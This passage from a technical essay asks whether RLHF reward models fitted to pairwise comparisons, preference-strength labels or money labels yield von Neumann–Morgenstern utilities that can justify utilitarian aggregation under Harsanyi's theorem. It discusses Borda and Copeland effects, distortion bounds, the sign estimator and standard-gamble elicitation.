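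Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer a model in which the errors are added to the utilities of outcomes. Each time the rater chooses, their utilities for *p*, *q* and *s* are 0, 1 and 2, each plus a separate error, and the rater maximises expected utility exactly. With Gumbel errors, the comparisons between sure responses come out the same as before. The rater picks *q* over the coin flip about 47 percent of the time (it would be 50 percent if the Gumbel distribution were symmetric). So a result close to half supports reading the reward as a VNM utility under either model, although under this one the reward is an average of utilities that change with each choice.

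The evidence on whether people maximise expected utility in money gambles is mixed. Someone who does should keep the same preference between a sure payment and a larger, risky one when the chance of winning each is reduced by the same factor. Echenique and Tserenjigmid count a group as preferring an option if it chooses that option more than half the time, and they prove that this test is fair to expected utility under several models of noise. Of 143 earlier experiments, 41 percent show a switch in the direction Allais predicted and 7 percent show the opposite switch. Experimenters have tended to pick gambles that produce the switch Allais predicted, and in a newer dataset with more varied gambles, each kind of switch appears only 10 percent of the time. A developer who assumes that people maximise expected utility in gambles between responses should at least run the coin-flip test.

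### Utility from choice frequencies

Measuring an option's value by how often people choose it is an older idea than VNM utility. *Time will tell* (2018) traces the argument to Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of sensation in 1860, and to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. Fechner held that two differences are equal if people notice them equally often.

In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), the economist Gérard Debreu showed how to derive a cardinal utility from choice frequencies, without any gambles. He assumed that whenever someone picks *a* over *b* at least as often as *c* over *d*, they also pick *a* over *c* at least as often as *b* over *d*. He also assumed that there are enough options to fill the gaps between frequencies. Under these assumptions, there is a scale on which a larger difference between two options always means that the person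 picks the higher one more often, and the scale is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

The tradition still has defenders. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) defines a "psychometric utility", whose differences represent both how strongly a person prefers one option and how easy the two are to compare. In *Choice-based cardinal utility*, Baccelli and Mongin (2016) cautiously defend the philosopher Patrick Suppes's view that choices can inform us about the strength of preferences as well as their order. They also point out that when expected utility is never negative, its square ranks lotteries in the same order. The VNM intervals are therefore fixed only once we decide to represent preferences by expected utility.

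Rewards depend on a similar decision about which scale to average. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the 2017 paper that popularised RLHF took its choice model from a rule of the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard, in which people choose each option with a probability proportional to its strength. As Lambert explains, a Bradley–Terry reward is the logarithm of such a strength. The strengths of *p*, *q* and *s* are 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The coin flip between *p* and *s* has an average strength of 4.2, which beats *q*, but on the reward scale the coin flip and *q* tie. Both scales predict the same choice frequencies, so the frequencies give no reason to average one rather than the other.

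A reward can be a good measure of how reliably a rater tells responses apart, and perhaps of how strongly they prefer them. But Harsanyi's proof uses expected utility at every step. Bouyssou and Vansnick's *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for VNM utility to coincide with a scale of preference differences. So even if a reward does measure strength of preference, it is a VNM utility only for raters who satisfy those conditions.

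### When the gap is harmless

With one rater, the gap does not matter if the developer uses only the top-ranked response. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1 both rank *s* first. The gap also does not matter if one model is better than another whichever intervals we use, for example if the better model gives *q* in some cases where the other gives *p* and otherwise behaves the same.

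Ordinary RLHF is in between, because the penalty keeps some probability on every response. Suppose the reference model gives each of the three responses a third of the time and $\beta=1$. After training on the rewards, the model gives *p*, *q* and *s* 9, 24 and 67 percent of the time. After training on the utilities, rescaled to the same range (0, 1.8 and 2), it gives them 7, 42 and 51 percent of the time. The order is the same, but training on the utilities makes the clumsy response, *q*, far more frequent. Aouad and colleagues note in an appendix that two rewards that rank responses in the same order give the same model when there is no penalty, but in general do not when there is one.

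### What a pooled fit measures

Now suppose many raters compare the responses and the developer fits one reward to all their answers. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda score, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random response from the comparison pool. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each response's reward must be zero, which gives

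$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big],$$

where $z$ is a random response from the pool. The right-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo already had this equation, and several people rediscovered it, including Bradley and Terry. The result assumes unlimited data and a separate free score for each response. A neural network that shares parameters across responses can depart from it, and can even reverse a preference that all raters share.

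A Borda ranking may not resemble any rater's preferences. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic case in which a third of raters rank three responses *a*, *b*, *c*, another third rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and the rest rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. Two thirds of raters then prefer *a* to *b*, two thirds *b* to *c*, and two thirds *c* to *a*. If the three responses appear equally often in comparisons, they all get the same Borda score and the same reward, although no rater is indifferent between any two of them. If *c* appears twice as often as each of the others, *b* comes first because most raters prefer it to *c*, even though no rater's preferences have changed. A rater's VNM utility describes that rater's preferences, so it can't depend on how often a developer samples a response.

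In real datasets, most pairs have only one label. Xiao and colleagues show that a reward fitted to such labels, or to majority votes, follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. The two results are consistent because, with one label for every pair, ranking responses by share of comparisons won gives the same order as ranking them by number of contests won. Copeland scores ignore the size of each majority, so they are even further from a sum of utilities.

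### Why win rates do not determine average utility

No method can recover the average utility from the pooled answers alone. For example, three populations might compare the same two responses. In the first, every rater is indifferent. In the second, 32 percent of raters value the first response five units more than the second, and 68 percent value it one unit less. The third has the same shares with the signs reversed. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the first response wins 50 percent of comparisons in all three populations, but its average advantage in utility is 0 in the first population, about +0.9 in the second, and about −0.9 in the third.

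More data from single comparisons would not help, because the true win rates are equal. The problem arises because the logistic curve flattens out, so a gap of five units adds only about twice as much to the win rate as a gap of one. Halpern and colleagues note that win rates identify average utility only if choice probabilities are linear in utility differences. Knowing which answers came from the same rater can help. Under some conditions on the form of the utilities, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the population's mix of preferences.

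Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility can be lost because of the missing information. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(k[u(x)-u(y)])$, with the same $k$ for everyone. The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any allowed policy could reach divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over populations, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1.

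If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}},$$

when there are many responses. This is 1.08 for $k=1$, 2.5 for $k=5$ and 5.0 for $k=10$. The proof constructs a population in which a small minority has a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for the rest, while everyone else has a small utility for all the other responses and 0 for the special one. For $k=5$, let the small utility be 0.01 and the minority 2.5 percent of users. Every response then wins half its comparisons, so no method can pick out the special response, although its average utility is 2.5 times that of any other.

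| Method | Distortion in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least the bound above, roughly $k/2$ for large $k$ |
| Nash learning from human feedback | Equal to the bound |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry reward, no limit on drift | At least about $k$ for large $k$, and at most the square of the bound |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry reward, limited drift | Can grow exponentially with $k$ |

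Nash learning from human feedback does not use a reward. It searches for a policy whose responses win, on average, at least half their comparisons against those of any other allowed policy.

Limiting how far the policy can drift from the reference model makes the pooled reward much worse. In Gölz and colleagues' construction, most comparisons involve a popular response *c*, which the reference model almost never gives. The rewards of the other two responses, *a* and *b*, therefore depend mainly on how each does against *c*. Because a tiny minority loves *b*, it wins slightly more comparisons against *c* than *a* does, even though *a* has a far higher average utility. The policy cannot move far enough to give *c* often, so it gives *b* rather than *a*. If developers also choose which pairs to compare in a correlated way, the distortion can be unlimited even for a fixed $k$.

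These are worst cases. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a single policy that can give different lotteries to different groups of users, and show that it meets the same bound within every group. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the policy is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring utility with other ratings. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

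The bound also approaches 1 as $k$ approaches 0. Raters with small $k$ are noisy, but their choices are more informative here because their choice probabilities are nearly linear in utility. As $k$ grows, raters choose their favourite almost every time, so their answers carry less information about how strongly they prefer it.

All of these results assume that the utility in the choice formula is the one to average. They measure the loss when developers pool comparisons, but not any loss from the difference between that utility and a VNM utility.

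### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues also try to recover the average utility, under an extra condition on how users differ. In their motivating example, a majority slightly prefers a response and a minority strongly opposes it. If the majority gains one unit and the minority loses $M$ units, the pooled fit gets the order wrong whenever $M$ is at least 3 and the majority's share is between 70 percent and $1-1/M$. For a loss of 100 units, that covers majorities from 70 to 99 percent.

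Aouad and colleagues also show where the bias comes from. Suppose each user's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the differences between the features of compared responses have a Gaussian distribution. The pooled fit is then proportional to a weighted average of the users' utilities, and each user's weight is the average variance of their answers. Users who are torn between most pairs therefore get larger weights than users with firm preferences. A user's weight shrinks only in inverse proportion to the size of their utilities, so the influence of the users who care most levels off. Aouad and colleagues conclude instead that it vanishes in the limit. Either way, the pooled reward in this special case is a weighted sum of utilities with positive weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem, although nobody chose the weights.

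Their remedy, the sign estimator, replaces the logistic loss with a count of errors. It picks the scores whose order agrees with the most user answers, regardless of the size of the differences in score. Suppose that users' departures from the average utility are symmetric, so that any pattern of departures is as common as its opposite. Then, of any two responses, the one with the higher average utility wins more than half of their comparisons, and the sign estimator recovers the order of the average utilities. If utilities are weighted sums of features, it recovers the average up to a positive multiple, which is enough for training because a developer can adjust $\beta$ to compensate. The error count is hard to minimise directly, so they use a smooth approximation and gradually make it steeper.

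The symmetry assumption rules out the example that motivates the method. In that example, 70 percent of people gain one unit of utility and 30 percent lose ten, so the departures from the average are +3.3 and −7.7, which are far from symmetric. The response that lowers average utility still wins 51 percent of comparisons, so the sign estimator ranks it first, as the pooled fit does.

In a simulation by Aouad and colleagues, the sign estimator recovered the average utility more accurately than the pooled fit. They used 200 "digital twins", which are language model personas based on real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of responses from a public dataset, they asked GPT-4o-mini how likely each persona was to prefer one response to the other, and fitted a utility to each persona's probabilities. Each utility was a vector of feature weights, so they could measure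 an estimate's error as its angle from the true average. With 200,000 simulated comparisons, the error was 63 degrees for the pooled fit and 41 degrees for the sign estimator. The pooled fit ranked 12 percent of pairs differently from the true average, and the sign estimator 8 percent.

When the researchers multiplied the variance of the personas' utilities by twelve, the errors rose to 74 and 50 degrees. A method that sorts users into two groups and fits a reward to each beat the pooled fit but did not beat the sign estimator. The personas' utilities did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the sign estimator can tolerate some asymmetry, though 41 degrees is still a large error. The simulation tests how well the sign estimator averages Bradley–Terry utilities. It can't test whether those are VNM utilities, because the "true" utilities are fitted to probabilities of choosing between sure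 responses and the simulation contains no choices between lotteries.

### Whether the appeal to Harsanyi succeeds

In an appendix, Aouad and colleagues use Harsanyi's theorem to justify learning a reward that adds up users' utilities. They add one premise to the theorem, that the social preference treats users symmetrically. They acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities are defined over deterministic outcomes, while the theorem's are defined over lotteries.

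That concession is enough to make the argument fail. Suppose the medicine example is changed so that *p* and *s* are answers on opposite sides of a political question and *q* is a balanced answer. Half of the users have the same numbers as before, and the other half have them in reverse.

| Response | Reward, first half | Reward, second half | Average reward | VNM utility, first half | VNM utility, second half | Average VNM utility |
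|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| *q* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *s* | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every user prefers *q* to a coin flip between *p* and *s*, with an expected utility of 0.9 against 0.5. The average reward is the same for both, so a collective preference based on it violates strong Pareto. Reweighting does not help, because every weighted sum of the two rewards gives *q* and the coin flip the same value. Using only the top-ranked response is no longer safe either. No positive weights on the rewards put *q* strictly first, whereas positive weights on the utilities do so whenever each half's weight is less than nine times the other's. Even a perfect estimate of the average reward would have the same fault, because the users' departures from that average are symmetric.

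The appeal would succeed if every user chose by the difference in expected utility plus noise, for lotteries as well as sure responses. Each user's reward would then be $k$ times their VNM utility plus a constant, with a larger $k$ for users who answer more consistently, and a sum of rewards would be a weighted sum of VNM utilities with positive weights. Aouad and colleagues assume the same amount of noise for everyone, which amounts to measuring each person's utility in units of their own noise. If two users had identical VNM utilities but one had a $k$ of 2 and the other a $k$ of 1, the first would get twice the weight solely because they answer more consistently.

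## Asking raters how much better one response is

A Bradley–Terry fit infers the size of an improvement from how often raters choose it. Developers can instead ask raters how much better one response is. The answer, called a preference-strength label, can be a grade such as "slightly better" or a sum of money. Such labels could distinguish a wrong dose from a clumsy sentence even when raters reject both equally often. But Harsanyi's theorem needs utility differences that describe how a rater chooses between gambles, and these questions still ask raters to compare individual responses, not gambles over them.

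### From grades to margins

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of a family of language models, describes a dataset of more than a million comparisons with grades. Raters chose one of two responses and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta's researchers turned each grade into a number $m$, called a margin, and subtracted it inside the usual loss:

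$$-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r-m).$$

"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" tests margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades, from strongest to weakest, and smaller margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the chosen response scores one unit higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 with no margin, 0.69 with a margin of 1, and 2.13 with a margin of 3. Training therefore pushes the two scores apart harder when the rater gave a stronger grade.

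With a single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows past the margin. With many labels for one pair, there is a best gap, which depends on both the margin and the win rate. If raters choose the first response 73 times in 100, and all of them call their choice significantly better, the best gap is 3.5 with Meta's larger margins, 1.6 with the smaller ones, and 1.0 without margins. The labels are the same in all three cases, so the gap differs only because of the developer's choice of margins.

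*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared margins with a scaled loss, $-m\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$, which has the same effect as repeating a pair $m$ times in the data. Here $m$ is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. The reward models were tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Models trained from scratch scored 91.5 percent with both the ordinary loss and margins, and 92.7 percent with the scaled loss. At Meta, accuracy on new comparisons rose from 62.5 percent without margins to 63.0 with the smaller margins and 62.9 with the larger ones. These gains are small, and accuracy only measures whether the better response scores higher, so it is weak evidence of whether the intervals are right. Meta's researchers also found that margins split the scores towards two extremes, and they warned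 that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts.

The two losses treat a minority with strong views differently. Suppose 73 raters in 100 find the first response slightly better and 27 find the second much better. The scaled loss weighs 73 against 3 × 27 = 81 and puts the second response ahead by 0.1. The margin loss puts the first ahead by 1.5, more than the 1.0 it would get without grades. Under the margin loss, each minority label already reduces the first response's lead almost as strongly as a logistic loss allows, so a bigger margin on those labels adds little.

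Wang and colleagues remove most such pairs before training. Three to five raters grade each pair, and the researchers average the three most similar grades. They drop the roughly 10 percent of pairs for which those three grades span more than two points. For example, if two raters find the first response slightly better and a third finds the second much better, the grades span four points, so the pair is dropped. They also drop the 22 percent of pairs whose average rounds to zero. The filters raise agreement between raters from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement, though removing disagreements is bound to raise it. The filtering makes sense if grades are noisy measurements of one true value. If raters want different things, it removes the pairs for which adding utilities would matter most.

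### Learning what the grades mean

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that these losses do not come from any model of how people assign grades, and that developers have to pick the margins by hand. They instead use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Their model adds logistic noise to a response's lead in reward, and thresholds divide the possible totals into grades. Suppose the thresholds are at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative thresholds for grades that favor the other response. If a response leads by 2, a rater calls it much better 27 percent of the time, better 35 percent and slightly better 20 percent. Otherwise, the rater calls the two equal or prefers the other one.

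Training fits the thresholds and the rewards together. On 448 new pairs, the model predicted the exact grade for 30 percent and came within one grade for 73 percent. Reward models trained with the older losses, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached at most 16 and 49 percent. On RewardBench, the new method had the best average for three of six combinations of dataset and base model.

Learned thresholds remove the need to pick margins by hand, but the unit of the reward is still partly arbitrary. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once a fit places every pair in the right grade, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss further. They therefore penalize large thresholds, and the strength of the penalty helps to set the unit. They report that when their model ranks a pair wrongly, it scores the worse response 0.5 higher on average, compared with 3.8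 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. But the two models have different units, so some of that difference may come from the penalty shrinking the scale.

For a single pooled reward, the unit is harmless because a developer can adjust $\beta$ to compensate. Differences between raters are harder to handle. The model applies the same thresholds to everyone, so it treats a rater who says "much better" freely as having stronger preferences.

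### Scores and comparisons disagree

A developer could also ask raters to score each response separately and then subtract the scores. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, checked whether such scores match direct comparisons. People scored single responses from 1 to 7 and, independently, compared responses in pairs. Across 500 pairs, the two methods agreed 41 percent of the time. In 45 percent of pairs only one method gave a tie, and in 14 percent the methods favoured opposite responses. Where neither method gave a tie, they conflicted about a third of the time.

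People also disagree when they are asked in the same format, so the format is not the only cause. On comparisons, a single rater matched the majority of three others only about 63 percent of the time. But raters' explanations suggest that the format changes what they look for. In one case, raters who compared two responses liked the denser one and found the other dull, while raters who scored them separately marked the denser one down.

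In HelpSteer2, the same raters scored both responses and then compared them, and their scores and comparisons agreed much more closely. The average grade had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. But when two responses had the same score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases, so a five-point scale misses many real preferences.

The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) reports that in a later dataset, HelpSteer3, scores add only modest information about which response raters prefer overall once their choices are known. This is unsurprising, since a choice already shows which response a rater prefers. The strength of a preference matters when a model can improve on one prompt only by getting worse on another.

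### Asking for money

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that learns only which response is better can always find the most preferred model. Suppose one model gives the better answer to a medical prompt and another writes the better poem. Two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the medical answer and the other about the poem. Their data are identical, so any such method gives them both the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them.

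The proof assumes noiseless comparisons between responses to the same prompt. If choices are noisy, their frequencies carry extra information, and Whitfill and Slocum need a separate argument that this information is misleading. They support that argument with the example of a spelling error and dangerous medical advice, which raters reject equally often. The theorem also doesn't cover comparisons between lotteries. These comparisons are ordinal too, but enough of them determine a VNM utility.

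Trade-offs between prompts occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss for 27 percent of the prompts ended higher than it began.

Their remedy is to ask raters for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Nobody actually paid. Five raters gave more than 25,000 such judgments, and said that each took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain comparison. (Some labels use a reference improvement worth 1 in place of dollars.) If $w$ is the amount for moving from response $y$ to response $y'$, the reward minimises

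$$\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2.$$

Here the reward gap between two responses is trained to match the amount raters give, so a gap that is too large is penalised as much as one that is too small. If a medical correction is worth $100 and two style changes are worth $0.20 each, the correction outweighs the two combined, although counting wins would favour the style changes.

A model trained on the stated amounts predicted them on held-out judgments with 56 percent lower squared error than a model trained on choices alone, so the amounts follow a pattern that a model can learn. The test favours the first model, though, because the second never saw amounts in training. Whitfill and Slocum also point out that the amounts are more tightly bunched than a logistic distribution, and they treat this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. The evidence is weak, because Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise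 within a single comparison but allows any spread of gaps across different pairs.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model once with DPO and once with a version of DPO that uses the amounts. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs on which each model favoured the preferred response.

| Pairs counted | DPO | With money labels |
|---|---|---|
| All, equally | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| All, weighted by stated amount | 52.8 | 56.7 |
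| All, weighted by importance as judged by another language model | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Differences of substance only | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Differences of style only | 66.7 | 55.6 |

The money labels mostly changed which pairs the model got right. It did better on pairs that raters or the judging model classed as important, and worse on style. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, its win rate was 5.9 percent, compared with 3.8 percent without the money labels. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. In a simulation where an existing reward model supplied the exact gaps, the version trained with gaps reached a 50 percent higher average reward than DPO.

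Another experiment asked raters to compare two whole models, which differed on only three prompts so that a rater could judge them directly. The method with money labels leaned towards the model the rater preferred in 90 percent of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83 percent. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92 and 33 percent, which add up to more than 100 because both methods count as right when the rater is indifferent. This is good evidence for adding amounts across prompts. It is less clear whether the experiment tests attitudes to risk, because a rater may think of each model as a bundle of three answers rather than a gamble over which prompt comes up.

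### What the amounts leave open

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that, with enough money labels, maximising the average fitted reward always yields the most preferred model. The proof assumes that the preference between models satisfies the VNM axioms, so there is a utility whose average ranks the models. It then sets the amount a rater would pay for an improvement equal to the difference in that utility. They justify this step by assuming that utility is quasi-linear in money, meaning that each extra dollar adds the same amount of utility whatever else the person has.

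Willingness to pay cannot confirm that assumption for VNM utility. Suppose a rater values each response $y$ at $v(y)$ dollars and, when nothing is uncertain, cares only about the total of $v(y)$ and the money they have left. They will pay up to $v(y')-v(y)$ to move from $y$ to $y'$. If their VNM utility is the total itself, the theorem applies. If it is the square root of the total, they will pay the same amounts, because taking square roots does not change which of two sure totals is larger. But they will turn down some gambles that a rater whose utility is the total would accept, and the fitted reward misranks those gambles.

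The way Whitfill and Slocum combine raters also needs care. They divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, and cite a theorem that multiplying a utility by a positive constant leaves the preference unchanged. This is true of one rater's preference, but dividing different raters' amounts by different constants can change the sign of the total. Suppose one rater's amounts have a standard deviation of $2 and another's have one of $20, and a change is worth $4 to the first rater and costs the second $10. The total is a loss of $6 before the division and a gain of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 after it, because the division gives the first rater's dollars ten times the weight of the second's.

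The standard deviation also depends on which prompts a rater received. No pair in the training data went to more than one rater, so someone who got many medical questions might name larger sums for that reason alone. Dividing by the standard deviation would then shrink all of their amounts.

Whitfill and Slocum say in a footnote that they are not aggregating preferences across people, and that the preference they want to satisfy is the developer's. On that reading, the five raters are all used to measure the developer's preference, and the division calibrates them. Their theorem does not support using the same division to add up the interests of different people.

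### Strength of preference and attitudes to risk

Even perfect strength labels describe a different scale from VNM utility. In *Group Preference Aggregation Rules Based on Strength of Preference*, Dyer and Sarin (1979) ask a person to rank differences between alternatives by strength of preference. They call a function $v$ a measurable value function if it reproduces this ranking, so that the person ranks the step from $b$ to $a$ at least as high as the step from $d$ to $c$ exactly when $v(a)-v(b)\ge v(c)-v(d)$.

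Suppose a rater finds *q* better than *p* by exactly as much as *s* is better than *q*. On a scale from 0 to 1, their values $v$ for *p*, *q* and *s* are then 0, 0.5 and 1. Their VNM utility $u$ could be the square root of $v$, which gives 0, 0.71 and 1 and ranks the responses in the same order. A coin flip between *p* and *s* has an expected utility of 0.5, so the rater refuses it and keeps *q*. They would accept a gamble between *p* and *s* only if the chance of *s* were above about 71 percent. A reward fitted perfectly to the margins would score *q* and the coin flip the same.

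A further axiom could rule this out. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, discuss a "connecting axiom" which implies that, for any four outcomes,

$$\tfrac12u(x)+\tfrac12u(y)\ge\tfrac12u(z)+\tfrac12u(w)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad v(x)-v(z)\ge v(w)-v(y).$$

Suppose a person can swap a coin flip between $z$ and $w$ for one between $x$ and $y$. Heads now gives them $x$ instead of $z$, and tails gives them $y$ instead of $w$. Under the axiom, they accept the swap exactly when the step from $z$ to $x$ is at least as large as the step from $y$ to $w$. The rater above violates the axiom by refusing the flip even though their two steps are equal. When there are enough intermediate outcomes, the axiom makes $u$ a positive affine transformation of $v$.

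A natural argument for the axiom is that heads and tails are equally likely, so it seems that only the sizes of the gain and the loss should matter. The axiom would also give VNM numbers a meaning apart from gambling, which would answer the economist Amartya Sen's complaint that they need not measure welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that it makes Harsanyi's position consistent, but they think it begs the question as an argument for that position, because it nearly assumes the equivalence in dispute. They add that most economists regard preference as purely ordinal and would not grant that $v$ exists.

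The axiom also rules out disliking risk as such. Someone may think two improvements equally large and still not want to gamble with a patient's dose. A developer, though, can treat the axiom as a hypothesis about raters instead of a premise in an ethical argument. The developer can test it by collecting strength labels, offering the same raters some coin-flip gambles, and checking whether the two sets of answers are consistent.

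### Adding strengths of preference without lotteries

A different aggregation theorem works with strength of preference directly. Harvey (1999), in *Aggregation of individuals' preference intensities into social preference intensity*, replaces preferences between lotteries with preferences between exchanges of outcomes, such as moving from $b$ to $a$. Each rater ranks exchanges by the differences in some function $v_i$, and the collective ranks them by the differences in some function $V$. The collective also satisfies strong Pareto for exchanges: it treats two exchanges as equal when every rater does, and it ranks one above the other when some rater does and none disagrees. Harvey's conclusion has the same form as Harsanyi's:

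$$V(a)=w_1v_1(a)+\dots+w_nv_n(a)+b,\qquad\text{with every } w_i \text{ positive.}$$

The earlier example of four responses shows why. Rater 1 cares only about brevity and rater 2 only about sources. Moving from *a* (long, no sources) to *b* (short, no sources) gives rater 1 what they want and does nothing for rater 2, and so does moving from *c* (long, sources) to *d* (short, sources). Each rater values the two exchanges equally, so the collective must too, which means $V(b)-V(a)=V(d)-V(c)$. Harsanyi's premises gave the same equation using two coin flips. Harvey's argument uses no probabilities, so the raters do not need to share beliefs about anything uncertain.

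The theorem needs enough outcomes to determine the relative sizes of the intervals. With only three responses, the values 0, 1, 3 and the values 0, 1, 4 put all the differences in the same order, yet neither is a positive affine transformation of the other. Suzuki (2019), in *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey’s Aggregation Theorem*, objects that Harvey does not say which conditions on preferences guarantee suitable functions, since necessary and sufficient conditions are known only for finite sets of outcomes. Suzuki's version uses five sufficient conditions. One of them, solvability, requires that outcomes exist to match one difference with another.

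Margins would have to add up before a developer could use the theorem with them. A rater who would pay $50 to move from *p* to *q* and $50 to move from *q* to *s* should pay $100 to move from *p* to *s*. A developer can check this without asking raters about gambles. The check is harder with grades, because if both steps already get the top grade, "much better", the scale has no higher grade for the move from *p* to *s*.

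If the data pass, Harvey's theorem supports ranking single responses by a weighted sum of the raters' values. That would be enough for a system that generates several responses and shows the user the one with the highest sum. The theorem does not deal with lotteries, so it does not support the usual training objective, which averages rewards over randomly sampled responses.

Harvey's sum can also conflict with Harsanyi's. Suppose half of the users assign values of 0, 0.5 and 1 to *p*, *q* and *s*, the other half assign 1, 0.5 and 0, and everyone's VNM utility is the square root of their value. With equal weights, Harvey's sum gives all three responses the same score. Harsanyi's ranks *q* first, with an average utility of 0.71 against 0.5 for each of the others. Every user prefers *q* to a coin flip between *p* and *s*, but a model trained on the average of the values gives *q* and the coin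 flip the same score, whatever weights the developer chooses.

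## Asking raters to choose between lotteries

A developer can learn which gambles a rater would accept by offering the rater some. Decision analysts and health economists have done this for decades, and most of their methods also work for people who judge AI systems.

The answers matter most when a system takes actions. Suppose a language model agent is tidying a user's folders and is not sure that its next command is safe. It can ask the user, or it can run the command, which will either finish the task or lose files. How likely must success be before a rater wants the agent to run the command?

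### The standard gamble

A standard gamble measures a rater's utility for an outcome directly, by asking the rater to make the comparison used in von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof. The developer sets the utility of the worst outcome, losing files, at 0 and that of the best, finishing the task, at 1. The developer then offers a gamble between the two and varies the chance of success until the rater finds the gamble exactly as good as having the agent ask. If that happens at 97 percent, asking has a utility of 0.97.

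Suppose the same rater has also compared the sure outcomes many times. They pick "task done" over "asks" 73 percent of the time, "asks" over "files lost" 95 percent, and "task done" over "files lost" 98 percent. Bradley–Terry rewards of 0 for "files lost", 3 for "asks" and 4 for "task done" fit these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, these rewards put "asks" at 0.75.

If the command has a 95 percent chance of success, running it has an expected reward of 3.8, compared with 3 for asking, so an agent trained on the reward runs it. But the rater's expected utility is 0.95 from running it and 0.97 from asking, so the rater wants the agent to ask. The agent and the rater disagree whenever the chance of success is between 75 and 97 percent. At 95 percent, an agent that runs the command in 1,000 such cases loses files about 50 times.

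Few people can name a figure like 97 percent unprompted, so researchers find it through a series of choices. In *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health*, people chose between their present health and an imaginary treatment that would either cure them completely or kill them. The software showed the risk as blackened faces in a grid of 100 and alternated between high and low values, in steps as small as 1 percent, until the person was indifferent. A developer can instead halve the range with each choice. Four choices narrow 100 percentage points to about 6, and six narrow them to 1.6, which is just enough to tell 0.97 from 0.95.

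If the worst outcome is terrible, the other utilities end up close together near 1. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, which uses gambles with death as the worst outcome, handles this by fixing the two lowest utilities at 0 and 1 during estimation and rescaling afterwards. A developer can also use closer anchors. If the agent could finish the task slowly, the rater might be indifferent between that and a coin flip between "asks" and "task done". Finishing slowly then has a utility of 0.985, which would be hard to measure precisely using gambles that risk losing files.

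### Checking with a second method

A single standard gamble produces a utility for almost any rater, even one who does not maximise expected utility. The developer can detect such a rater only by measuring the same utility in another way.

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) compares several methods, including the certainty-equivalent method, which keeps the gamble fixed and varies the sure outcome until the person is indifferent between the two. This method needs outcomes that vary along a scale, such as money, years of life or minutes of work saved. Responses to a prompt usually have no such scale.

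Their own trade-off method also needs a scale, but it does not depend on how accurately people treat probabilities. Suppose a rater considers how many minutes an agent saves. One agent saves 9 minutes if its first attempt works and 4 if it does not. Another saves $X$ minutes if its first attempt works and only 1 if it does not. The developer raises $X$ until the rater is indifferent, say at 16. The developer then replaces the 9 with 16 and asks again, and this time the rater is indifferent at 25. If $p$ is the chance that the first attempt works, the two answers give

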